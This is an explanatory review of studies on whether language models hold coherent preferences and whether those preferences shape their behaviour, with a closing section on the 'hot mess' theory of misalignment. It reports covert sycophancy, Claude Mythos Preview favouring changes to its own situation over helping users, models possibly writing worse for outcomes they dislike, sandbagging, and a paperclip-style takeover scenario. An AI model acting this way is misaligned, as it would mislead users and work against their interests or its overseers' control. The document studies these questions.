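Position bias matters more here than in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues, who interpret the bias as indifference, averaged over both orders before looking for cycles. Wang and colleagues presented the options in random order and counted cycles in the raw answers, so a tendency to pick the first option creates cycles. The Bradley-Terry fit removes the bias from the scores but not from the cycle counts.

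Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include all the models, because they consider a model incoherent whether its cycles come from position bias or from inconsistent utilities. This makes sense for someone who will ask a model one question and act on the reply. But a model that picks whichever task comes first does not have circular preferences between tasks, so cycles caused by position should not count if the aim is to learn whether larger models have more orderly preferences about content.

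Removing the biased models also makes a trend harder to detect, because most of them are weak and fewer models remain at the low end. For the occupational tasks, the filter removes five of the eight lowest-scoring models on the Intelligence Index. Asking each pair in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, would have avoided the choice of whether to remove the biased models.

The fall in cycles may come from reasoning, from capability, or from both, because the six models with the lowest scores all answered without reasoning and the six with the highest scores could all reason first. Reasoning models had much less position bias, averaging 94 points against 230 for non-reasoning models on the questions, and 101 against 417 on the occupational tasks. The six models that the filter removed from the question results all answered without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues also found that reasoning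 made the same GPT-5.4 models more consistent on their ladders, so reasoning is a plausible cause. Reporting the cycle trend separately for reasoning and non-reasoning models would help, though it would leave only nine to eleven models in each group.

The trends in cycles and in preference strength are also nearly the same result. Each answer is a single draw at temperature 1, so a model with weak preferences will often choose against its own ranking, and by the p(1 − p) formula this alone produces more cycles. Larger models may therefore have fewer cycles because they choose more decisively, even if their rankings are no better ordered.

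Wang and colleagues also checked their 15 correlations against the six other capability measures, and 14 kept the same sign on all six. The trends therefore do not depend on one firm's index. The check does not settle whether reasoning or position bias explains the trends, because the measures rank the models similarly (their rank correlations with the Intelligence Index run from 0.75 to 0.97). The questions give moderate support to the claim that coherence rises with capability, and the occupational tasks add little.

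### Preferences that training does not obviously explain

Unsurprisingly, models avoid obscene questions and favour those they can answer helpfully. Wang and colleagues are more interested in three preferences that developers seem to have no reason to want.

The first is an aversion to tedium. The team matched tedious and creative tasks by output length, since 80 metaphors take more text than 80 temperatures. They estimated how often a model chose the shorter version across a range of lengths, then subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. This gap tends to be larger in models that score higher on the Intelligence Index, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason and 0.58 (p = 0.10) among the nine that never do. Wang and colleagues point out that the aversion works against developers, whose customers want to hand over tedious work.

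The tedious tasks are also easier to get wrong than the metaphor task, because every item has a right answer and the prompt tells the model not to show its working. A model that gets 99% of items right has about a 45% chance of a perfect list of 80 and about a 20% chance of a perfect list of 160. A model trained to give correct answers might therefore choose the shorter list to avoid mistakes, and a more capable model might judge that risk better. Including a task that is dull but hard to get wrong, such as copying out a long list, would help show whether models are avoiding tedium or mistakes.

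The second preference is for leisure questions, which nearly every model ranked above all the human-written categories, often by hundreds of Elo points. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against what they call a naïve hypothesis, that models trained to be helpful would prefer the questions people really ask. But the leisure questions are the only ones that a language model wrote, and they are designed to elicit text that the models already tend to produce, so a preference for familiar material would produce the same ranking. The leisure questions also resemble what the models do in only one kind of free time. When the models could write whatever they wanted, 84% of their 400 essays were contemplative, according to the model that labelled them, but when they had a terminal and web access, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro turned to mathematical pictures and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

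The third is an aversion to questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. They had each model label 514 questions on 15 features and estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. A question rated high for "uncomfortable truth" scored 310 points lower than an otherwise similar question rated low, which means a model would choose the low-rated question about six times as often. All twenty models showed a strong aversion. The labels are subjective, and the models agreed only moderately on this label, but the effect was strongest when the team used each model's own labels.

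Wang and colleagues call preferences like these emergent, meaning that training objectives do not explain them. They acknowledge that they could not test this because they had no base models (models that have been through pre-training only) for comparison. They argue that nobody would have trained for these preferences on purpose, but training could still have caused them unintentionally. They suggest such a cause for covert sycophancy. Earlier training rewarded flattery, and later efforts to remove it may have left models that avoid the situation altogether.

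Anthropic can judge this better because it knows how it trained its models. It asked Claude Mythos Preview to choose between changes to its own situation that the model had suggested, such as more input into its training, and helping a user or avoiding harm in a small way. The model chose the change over saving a user a few hours 83% of the time, and over sparing someone an insult 12% of the time. Anthropic calls these preferences emergent because it did not directly train them. But it trains its models on a written constitution that discusses Claude's uncertain moral status, and it traced the model's hedging about its own experiences to related training data. The model's preferences about its situation could have a similar indirect source.

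In the same test, more recent Claude models were the most consistent, but answers still depended on context. Anthropic asked each question 30 times with different wordings and orders, and Mythos Preview disagreed with its majority answer only 8% of the time. Yet it preferred changes over minor helpfulness 59% of the time when the prompt did not mention Anthropic's model welfare team and at least 83% of the time when it did.

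### What diagnostic decisions imply

Wang and colleagues (2026) cite *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models have "only moderate internal coherence". Yamin, Tang and colleagues describe the coherence they found as "substantial but imperfect", and their study did not include task choices.

Researchers gave models clinical information and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, they asked for the probability that the patient was ill. They used both sets of answers to estimate the relative weight each model's decisions implied for avoiding a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral.

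Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a missed illness 5 and a deferral 0.6. If a patient has a 20% chance of being ill, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for diagnosing illness, 0.2 × 5 = 1 for ruling it out and 0.6 for deferring, so the model should defer. At 50%, diagnosing illness has an expected penalty of 0.5 and is the best choice. Yamin and colleagues fitted the penalties with a random utility model, then counted how often the language model's decision had the lowest expected penalty. They repeated the count with the penalties that the models reported when asked directly.

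| Model | Decisions that match fitted costs | Decisions that match self-reported costs | Match to refitted costs when the prompt gives the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 90.6% |

The fitted costs describe the decisions much better than the self-reports, at least for the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models. But some of this agreement is easy to achieve, because in some settings the models almost always deferred, and a low enough cost of deferral explains this whatever the patient's condition. As with the flat curves on the ladders, a model can score high while barely responding to the options.

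When Yamin and colleagues added the true probability of illness to the prompt, or even the model's own earlier estimate, the models deferred less and the implied cost of deferral rose. New information should change a coherent agent's beliefs but not how much it minds a missed illness. The models were consistent within each prompt, especially when it contained a probability, but their apparent values shifted between prompts.

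The study provides little evidence about scale because it covers only four configurations of three models. GPT-5 matched its fitted costs less often with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning, unless the prompt supplied a probability. The decisions also affect no real patients, so by the standard Wang and colleagues apply to the trolley scenarios, they are not revealed preferences either.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examined a related inconsistency, in which a model's bets conflict with its stated beliefs. If a model puts the chance of an event at 60% but refuses a bet that pays 2 if the event happens and costs 1 if it doesn't, it turns down an average gain of 0.8. Such conflicts were much rarer in the most capable models, which agrees with the trend Wang and colleagues report. The answers of less capable models sometimes seemed to express one underlying estimate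 on mismatched scales. Mismatched scales may also partly explain what Yamin and colleagues saw, since models often reported exaggerated versions of the cost ratios their decisions implied.

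## Whether stated preferences change how well a model works

People usually work harder for outcomes they want more. If a language model's ranking of outcomes motivates it in a similar way, its work should improve when an outcome it ranks highly depends on the result. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven chat models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* and found no improvement.

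### Writing for a sponsor

Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the forced-choice procedure from *Utility Engineering* on newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and two Qwen models. They fitted a separate Thurstonian ranking for each model in four domains. Three domains cover lives saved, grouped by religion in one, nationality in another and animal species in the third ("60 giant pandas are saved from dying"). The fourth covers policy proposals.

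Across the 28 combinations of model and domain, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% in each. Many of these choices were easy, such as whether to save 1,000 people or one. Accuracy averaged 98.6% for religions and 92.1% for policies, where there were no numbers to compare.

Each model then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, incident postmortems (reports on technical failures) and Chinese-to-English translations. The prompt described a blind competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's text was chosen as the best. Zhou and Ackerman gave the model the same task twice and changed only the outcome, which came once from the top third of the model's ranking and once from the bottom third.

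Three other language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini) compared the two texts in both orders, without seeing the sponsor's promise, and could declare a tie. They compared 8,400 pairs in total, 75 for each combination of model, task and domain.

### No advantage for preferred outcomes

The judges tied on 54% of the pairs. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. A rate of 50% would mean the outcome made no difference.

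Zhou and Ackerman also tested the 28 combinations of model and task separately. They counted a combination as positive only if its interval, widened to allow for 28 tests, lay entirely above 50%, and none did. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because each combination had about 138 pairs on average, excluding ties. A model would have needed to win about 64% of them to count as positive, so this test would almost always have missed a true win rate of 55%.

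The overall average is more informative because its interval includes only small effects. Even at the upper end, the preferred outcome would have produced the better text in about 25 of every 100 pairs and the worse text in about 21, and the rest would have been ties.

The paper says the judges decided by majority vote, but the researchers' post about the experiment on the forum LessWrong, *do llms have desires*, says the results include only unanimous verdicts. A unanimity rule would help explain the many ties.

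### What the controls rule out

The same result would appear if the tasks left no room for better work, if the judges couldn't recognize better work, or if the models ignored the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran several comparisons with the same tasks and judges. The table shows the share of untied pairs won by the text named first in each comparison.

| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations |
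|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Instruction to make maximum effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| Preferred outcome against a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 50.7% | 49.0% |

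In the effort comparison, both prompts promised funding for healthcare at a children's hospital, and one also told the model that the task was extremely important and that it should do its best. The added instruction improved the text in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement.

However, Zhou and Ackerman picked these tasks because a strong instruction to try harder improved models' scores on them. A similar instruction had not raised scores on three standard benchmarks of science, mathematics and coding. The control is therefore a good check on the method but doesn't show that urging models to try harder works in general. The extra checks on benchmarks are also not very informative, because an incentive was unlikely to change the scores if a direct order to try harder had not changed them. On the coding benchmark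 LiveCodeBench, models solved 57.7% of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a dispreferred one and 57.3% for none.

The judges may also have rewarded length, since they tended to favour longer texts, and the effort instruction added about 17 words to an essay and 66 to a postmortem. But another language model, rating the texts on qualities such as depth of argument, scored those written with the effort instruction higher on several qualities even after an adjustment for length. The effort instruction moved 88.1% of 59 text features in the direction the judges favoured, while preferred outcomes moved 52.5%, about what chance would produce. The one possible exception was grant abstracts, which were about five words longer for preferred outcomes, but this difference was not significant after a correction for multiple tests.

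Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" improved 10 of the 28 combinations, so an indirect cue can raise quality even when the prompt doesn't tell the model to try harder. The cue does still describe how good the writer should be.

The harmful outcomes included research on bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups. After Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals, texts from prompts that named these outcomes lost more often than they won against texts from a prompt that named no outcome. The sentence about the sponsor therefore did affect what the models wrote.

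The last row of the table shows that the models had room to improve, since the effort instruction easily beat the plain prompt about the children's hospital. But the preferred outcomes did no better than that prompt. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not change this result.

If the incentives were merely weak, the preferred outcome should win more often when the gap between the two utilities is wider. But each extra unit of that gap multiplied the odds of winning by only 1.03 (interval 0.93 to 1.14). The fitted gaps are only a rough measure of preference strength because the models answered the forced choices at temperature 0, but they still separate outcomes near the top of a ranking from those near the bottom.

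### Whether a motivated model would write differently

A model could care about these outcomes and still show no difference between the high and low conditions. Most of the low-ranked outcomes are still good, such as one person saved from a terminal illness. If better writing raises a model's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, it saves 200 more lives on average when the prize is 1,000 lives, and 0.2 more when the prize is one. If writing well has no downside for the model, it should do its best in both cases. People limit their effort because it tires them, but it is unclear whether anything similar applies to a language model.

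The comparisons with no outcome answer much of this objection. The effort instruction improved the model's work, so a model that cared about saving 1,000 people should have made the same improvement to save them, at least compared with when nothing was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman found that it did not, and that prompts offering outcomes with higher utilities did not win more often against the empty prompt.

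The policy domain is a better test because the low-ranked policies include ones that the models oppose, such as a total ban on abortion. A model that cared about the outcome would do best to lose when writing for one of these. There is a hint of this among the tenth of pairs with the widest utility gaps, where the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. According to *do llms have desires*, the excess over 50% comes entirely from the policy domain and seems to reflect worse writing for disliked policies. It may be chance, since this is one group out of ten and Zhou and Ackerman report no significant trend in any single domain.

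It does fit the result for harmful outcomes, which any chat model would probably rank near the bottom. Models may hold back for outcomes they strongly oppose without trying harder for those they favour. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them, and that training could also lead to weaker answers regardless of how the models rank the outcomes. They did not fit utilities for these outcomes. Doing so, and adding outcomes that are bad but not forbidden, would help separate the two explanations.

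### Disbelief and helpfulness training

The models may not have believed the sponsor existed. A reader of the LessWrong post raised this, and the reply was that harmful outcomes in the same prompts had changed the writing. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also reviewed the models' written reasoning and found signs of belief much more often than signs of suspicion.

The results with harmful outcomes only partly address the objection that models may not believe the prompts. They show that the models read the sentence, but a model trained to avoid bioweapons might react to the word even in a prompt it considered fictional. The models' reasoning is better evidence, though a model might not write down its doubts. Disbelief would also be a problem for the original forced choices, since replying "A" or "B" doesn't affect whether a panda lives.

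Another possibility is that training for helpfulness weakens the influence of preferences. Developers reward models for good answers whatever the user's purpose, so a model might learn to write equally well for any sponsor. The controls cannot rule this out, because the effort instruction is a user request, which a helpful model should respond to. Testing base models might help, but Zhou and Ackerman tested only chat models. Whether a preference is absent or suppressed doesn't matter to someone using these models today, but it matters a great deal for predicting how a model with different training would behave, because a suppressed preference could start to influence its work.

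A model's preferences might also affect what it recommends or refuses, or how long it keeps trying, without changing how well it writes, so measuring writing quality may miss their effects.

### Donation advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute looked for several of these effects in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They tested five models from two unnamed developers, using 72 entities of a single kind, also unnamed. They asked the models which of each pair "has the most positive impact on the world". A ranking built from these answers closely matched one that the models gave directly for 36 of the entities, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

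In a separate conversation, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to donate to. The models' advice closely followed their earlier rankings of the entities, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

Slama and colleagues describe this as behaviour that follows preferences without any instruction to act on them. But a model that considers one entity the most beneficial and then recommends donating to it is giving the same opinion twice, and the second prompt asked for larger sums for "more useful" entities. The result shows that the opinion is stable across conversations, which helps predict the model's advice, but not that the model is pursuing anything.

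The refusals are more interesting because users would not know the model's ranking affected them. Models often declined to choose between two entities, so the team repeated each question up to 100 times until it got a usable answer. Questions about low-ranked entities needed more attempts in all five models, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

Controversy could produce the same pattern, because a contested organization is likely both to rank low and to prompt a neutral reply. In three of the models, a need for neutrality accounted for 27% to 30% of refusals involving the least preferred quarter of entities, but only 1% to 2% of those involving the most preferred quarter. Ratings of how controversial each entity is would show whether preference has any effect beyond that of controversy.

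Slama and colleagues tested task performance with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user told the model that a correct answer would win a $1,000 prize for a named entity. Two models were more accurate when the prize would go to an entity they preferred, with rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.64 between preference and accuracy. A third tended to be less accurate for preferred entities, but this effect was significant on only one of the two sets of questions. Two others showed no relationship.

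The correlations make the effect look larger than it was, because a rank correlation measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another, not by how much. In the model with the strongest pattern, accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 89.5%, a difference of about 64 correct answers in 9,427 questions. That could matter to a researcher looking for hidden motives, but it would hardly matter to a user.

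The team also tested the models on agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The tasks were 53 general problems from the GAIA benchmark and 16 cybersecurity challenges, run with each model's five most and five least preferred entities. None of the models did significantly better for preferred entities, though Slama and colleagues warn that the test could have missed small effects. The models worked with as little reasoning as the developers' settings allowed. According to the Institute's summary, the study did not directly measure sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test.

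A model's preferences may affect its persistence more than its accuracy. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when an agentic task leads to a donation, models' persistence depends on who receives the money. This need not conflict with the null result on GAIA, because Slama and colleagues used a level of GAIA whose problems take fewer than five steps, which gives a model little chance to give up early.

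Zhou and Ackerman suggest that seemingly misaligned preferences are likely not a safety concern, because they do not motivate behaviour. The evidence on writing quality supports a narrower conclusion. A model that ranks some people's lives above others may write equally good essays for either group, but its ranking could still affect its advice on where to send aid, directly and without acting as an incentive.

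### Stated values and chosen actions

A ranking can also fail to predict a model's other choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers and used them to predict the outcomes of games. It compared predictions with outcomes only in the final round, where a player has no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff, while errors for the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

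*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) studied mismatches between the values that seven models stated and the actions they chose. The models said whether they agreed with each of 56 values, such as loyalty or social power, in 132 settings that combined a country with a topic, such as health in Nigeria. They then chose between two written actions, one that expressed the value and one that went against it. In one example about work in India, a model rejected social power but chose to make decisions for its team and enforce its own deadlines.

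Shen and colleagues call the gap between values and actions substantial. Their main measure, an F1 score, ranged from about 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match. But the F1 score does not count cases in which a model endorsed a value and chose the matching action, which were the majority. For example, if a model's stated value and its action both favor the value in 80 of 100 cases, both reject it in 5, and disagree in 15, they match 85% of the time, but the F1 score is 0.4.

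The share of mismatched cases ranged from 14.3% for GPT-4o to 19.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some mismatches may occur because an action doesn't express its value well, which can make a model appear inconsistent. When people from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90, they judged 88% of the actions correct.

The "actions" are also only descriptions that a model picks from, so the study compares one kind of stated preference with another. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had their models perform tasks.

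### Size

None of these studies tests whether the link between preferences and behaviour grows stronger with model size. Slama and colleagues leave the question to future work. They suggest that more coherent preferences might influence behaviour more, or that larger models might have more consistent rankings that affect their behaviour no more than smaller models' rankings do. The developers and models are anonymous, so readers can't check this from the data.

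Zhou and Ackerman tested models of different sizes but left out the latest frontier models because of the cost. The smallest model with a published size was the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Its utilities predicted 93.6% of its held-out choices, almost as well as the average model's, and it wrote no better for its preferred outcomes than the others did. In the data from Shen and colleagues, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had mismatches in 16.1% of cases and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 in 14.7%. This difference is small, and the two models also had different developers and training.

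The closest thing to a trend is still the one for open questions in *Utility Engineering*. It concerns what a model says in its answer, as in the donation advice, not how much effort the model puts into its work.

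## A 2023 survey that rated smarter agents as less coherent

In March 2023, two years before *Utility Engineering*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain, published an essay called *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. "Hot mess" is American slang for a person in obvious disorder. His theory is that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent, and his evidence was a survey of people he knew.

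### The assumption behind the survey

Sohl-Dickstein was responding to a well-known argument about AI risk. In his summary, people build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans, then improve them until they are superintelligent, meaning much more intelligent than any person or institution. These machines are extremely effective at achieving whatever goal they have. If that goal differs even slightly from what people want, the result is a disaster, because taking power and resources is a useful step towards almost any goal. In his example, a paperclip company tells a machine to maximize production, and the machine overthrows governments so it can cover the Earth in factories.

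He thinks the third step relies on an unstated assumption. A machine could be smarter than everyone and still not take over the world if its goals kept changing. The argument requires a machine that pursues one well-defined goal much more consistently than any human or human institution does, a property he calls supercoherence.

He gives several reasons to doubt that intelligence brings supercoherence. Humans seem to be the smartest creatures, yet they change their goals and sabotage themselves. When language models do something unexpected, they are almost never pursuing some other clear goal, and a small change in the prompt or the random seed often changes what they do. Acting only to maximize one utility function is also a severe constraint, and he expects it to be harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

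In his view, training a model on a fixed objective doesn't necessarily make it coherent either. A language model first learns to predict text, but people use it for tasks where that objective doesn't apply. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, usually lacks a stable objective even during training, because the algorithms learn from outdated data and often involve several models that change together.

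### How the survey worked

The fourteen participants all had or were working towards a PhD, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them each listed examples from one category: well-known machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, or institutions such as companies and governments. The lists had 60 entries in total, including an oak tree, an ant, the US Congress and OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3.

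Five people then sorted all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence, so no rater could adjust one ranking to fit a belief about the other. One of the intelligence raters had also written the list of organisms. Sohl-Dickstein kept his hypothesis from the raters and shuffled the starting order for each of them.

He told the first group that intelligence meant capability, not competence, and asked them to try to ignore how effectively an entity used its intelligence. He phrased the second group's question in three ways, asking how well one fixed utility function could explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fit a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He told raters to judge machine learning models by their behaviour in use, not during training.

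The three phrasings can give different answers. A company that pursues only growth and borrows itself into bankruptcy has a single goal but undermines it. A doctor who divides her week between patients, children and a choir has several goals, but she doesn't undermine herself if she always resolves conflicts between them the same way. A rater could reasonably judge either one more coherent.

The definition also differs from preference coherence. A model can rank 500 outcomes without any cycles and do nothing to bring any of them about. Conversely, as one reader of the essay pointed out, a rock might seem to pursue a consistent goal, but it lacks complete preferences because it doesn't prefer anything to anything else.

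### What the raters reported

Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entry's positions across the raters and plotted average intelligence against average coherence, separately for living creatures (including humans), organizations and machine learning models. In all three groups, the entries that one set of raters considered more intelligent tended to be those the other set considered less coherent. The essay gives no correlation coefficients, but the relationship looks strong for living creatures and machine learning models and moderate for organizations.

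When Sohl-Dickstein plotted all 60 entries together, rated coherence fell as rated intelligence rose within each group, but the groups sat at different levels. Raters considered machine learning models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this, because greater intelligence only persists in a species if it helps the animal survive and reproduce. He also wonders whether organizations' internal rules let them direct many people towards a more coherent goal than one person could manage.

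He warns that comparisons between groups are less reliable than comparisons within them. At least one rater ranked every organization as more intelligent than every individual human, because organizations consist of humans and the rater saw no other way to compare them.

The essay doesn't plot humans separately, although they might be the most interesting group for anyone wondering about agents of human-level intelligence and above. One reader who looked at the humans alone thought they gave the hypothesis little support. This was a weak test because the person who wrote the list was uncomfortable naming people whom others consider stupid. The list therefore included only people of about average intelligence and above, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to see.

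### Disagreement about coherence

Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot experiment and its results "suggestive rather than definitive", since they combine the subjective judgments of a few people with similar backgrounds. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, and he thinks they may have understood the question differently. The trend still seems robust to him because the error bars on the average positions are smaller than the effect.

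Small error bars don't show that the raters shared an interpretation, though. If two of the six raters sorted the list strictly from simplest to most complex and the other four sorted it at random, the average ranking would still have a correlation of about 0.71 with simplicity. The averages would span about 20 places, while the error bars would extend only about 6 to 8 places in each direction. If the intelligence ranking was roughly the reverse of the simplicity ranking, the plot would show a clear negative trend caused entirely by those two raters.

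Random disagreement alone would not create such a trend, so at least some raters probably saw smarter entities as less coherent. But a plot of averages can't show how many did, or what they meant by "coherent".

### Do the ratings describe behaviour?

Readers discussed the essay on LessWrong under the title *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Several objected that the survey measured impressions. It did not observe the choices of the entities being rated, such as an oak tree and GPT-3, so the finding is that entities rated as more intelligent tended to be rated as less coherent.

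One commenter suggested that raters had interpreted coherence as simplicity. An oak tree seems coherent because it is easy to describe, but it would not pull a lever to get water when it was dry. Similarly, a ball rolling downhill can be described as minimizing its potential energy, but few people would say it was trying to get to the bottom.

Sohl-Dickstein had raised a version of this problem himself. He writes that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand fewer of crows' actions because crows are smarter. A sensible action looks like a mistake to someone who can't see the reason for it, so the ratings would show the same downward trend even if intelligence had no effect on coherence.

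Another explanation is that intelligent agents have more opportunities to be inconsistent. An amoeba can do so little that it hardly has a chance to undermine itself. We call a person disorganized if they run the heater with the window open, but not a thermostat, because it can't close the window.

One commenter attributed this result to the wider variety of environments in which intelligent agents live. Another replied that the simpler agents in the survey often live in more environments than the complex ones. Ants occupy far more habitats than sloths, and ResNet-18, a small image-recognition model from the list, probably runs in more devices than its larger successors. The second commenter concluded that the range of behaviour, rather than of environments, grows with intelligence, and that the power this gives an agent over its surroundings outweighs the disadvantages.

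If smarter agents were rated less coherent because they have a wider range of behaviour, a fair comparison would give every agent the same choices. The forced-choice studies do this. Each model in *Utility Engineering* chose between outcomes from the same set of 500, so a large model could not score worse than a small one just because it can do more. This may partly explain why the survey and the preference studies show opposite trends.

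### Less tidy and more effective

An agent can also become less coherent and still get better at reaching its goals. Sohl-Dickstein accepts this and suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that uses 90% of it coherently has an effective capability of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that uses only 30% coherently has 30. A smarter agent is therefore more effective only if its capability grows faster than its coherence falls, and he argues that researchers should measure whether this happens.

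A commenter defended the argument about AI risk by replacing "intelligence" with the same product, intelligence times coherence, wherever it appears. The commenter argued that developers select for this product anyway, because a model that can't stick to a task will do badly in training and in the market. Another commenter, Lauro Langosco, proposed replacing intelligence on the horizontal axis with capability, meaning how good an entity is at getting more of what it wants.

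That change could reverse the trend. The survey's raters were instructed to ignore how well an entity uses its intelligence, which includes whether it keeps undermining its own plans. The instruction kept the two rankings separate, as the design required, but it also excluded the quality that the third step of the risk argument depends on. One commenter noted that humans are far less consistent than amoebas by most people's standards, and still kill them by the million with bleach.

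Some commenters also rejected the essay's claim that most work on AI risk assumes supercoherence. One commenter was already planning for AI systems about as messy as people.

### Which entries made the lists

How the lists came about may have created some of the trend, an objection one commenter applied to the organizations. Suppose that intelligence and coherence are unrelated, so that a quarter of organizations have both qualities, a quarter have neither, and the rest have one or the other. If people only hear about organizations with at least one of the two, those with neither never make the list. All the unintelligent organizations on the list are then coherent, but only half of the intelligent ones are. The list shows a negative relationship that doesn't exist among organizations in general.

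The commenter did not think this applied to animals and plants, but it might apply to the machine learning models. The request was for well-known models, and a model can become well known for being powerful or for doing one job reliably.

The results for machine learning models have other problems too. The four lists have 60 entries in total, an average of 15 each, and every model on the list dates from before ChatGPT had been available for six months. The entries include a simple classifier that sorts small pictures into ten categories, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and GPT-3. These systems differ in purpose as well as capability, so comparing the classifier, a narrow tool, with GPT-3, a general one, provides little evidence about what happens when developers make a larger version of the same model.

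It is also unclear what the raters thought they were judging. A commenter who checked the raw data found that only two of the five intelligence raters placed GPT-3 above an oak tree. Someone who considers a tree more intelligent than GPT-3 probably has a different idea of intelligence from the one in the argument about superintelligence.

### If the trend reverses

Even a well-established trend could fail to hold at higher levels of intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein mentions that sufficiently intelligent agents might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, as people perhaps do when they found an organization with a mission. One commenter expected this to begin somewhere above average human intelligence, but disliked holding that belief because no experiment at the time could test it.

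Sohl-Dickstein offers a more testable version. He writes that if intelligence and coherence started to rise together, it would be a warning sign of the more dangerous kind of misalignment. Two years later, Mazeika and colleagues reported such a rise, but in stated preferences rather than in the pursuit of goals, so it is not clearly the sign he meant.

### From ratings to measurements

At the end of the essay, Sohl-Dickstein suggests asking more people, deliberately varying the definition of coherence, and replacing sorting with pairwise questions, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter, which would allow Elo scores. He would rather replace the ratings with objective measures. For machine learning models, the number of parameters or the computing power used in training could stand in for intelligence, and how little performance changes with the random seed or the wording of a task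 could stand in for coherence. For animals and organizations, he suggests estimating how much of a scarce resource, such as food or money, goes to activities unrelated to survival or to the organization's mission.

A footnote describes an AI's failures as a combination of bias, which is a consistent departure from what people want, and variance, which is unpredictability. Researchers later used this idea. The hot mess theory predicts that variance will dominate the failures of a superintelligent system.

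Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) turned this into a measurement of error-incoherence in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually running each model at least 30 times on every question. Sohl-Dickstein, who had moved to Anthropic, co-wrote the paper. Anthropic describes the work as taking the hypothesis from survey data to empirical measurement.

The new measure is based on models' answers instead of people's impressions of the models, and it can compare models within one family. It is also narrower, because it covers only mistakes on tasks with a known right answer. Hägele and colleagues still include the 2023 survey among their evidence that more intelligent systems are often more incoherent. To do so, they reversed the raters' coherence rankings and labelled the result error-incoherence, although the raters had not judged errors.

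## Splitting model errors into systematic and random parts

Hägele and colleagues tested the hot mess theory on language models by measuring whether errors become more scattered as models grow and tasks get longer. A model pursuing the wrong goal would instead make the same mistake repeatedly. The team did the research in summer 2025, in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

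### Squared bias plus variance

Suppose a model estimates the length of a 10-metre wall many times. Its bias is the gap between its average estimate and the true length. Its variance is the average squared distance between its estimates and their own average. The average squared error is the sum of two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Statisticians usually apply this formula to training by asking how much a model's predictions would change if someone trained it again. Hägele and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and run it repeatedly. The variance then comes from the random choice of tokens and, in some tests, from changing the solved examples in the prompt.

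Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes average out to the right answer. Here are two invented models that estimate the wall:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Larger model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

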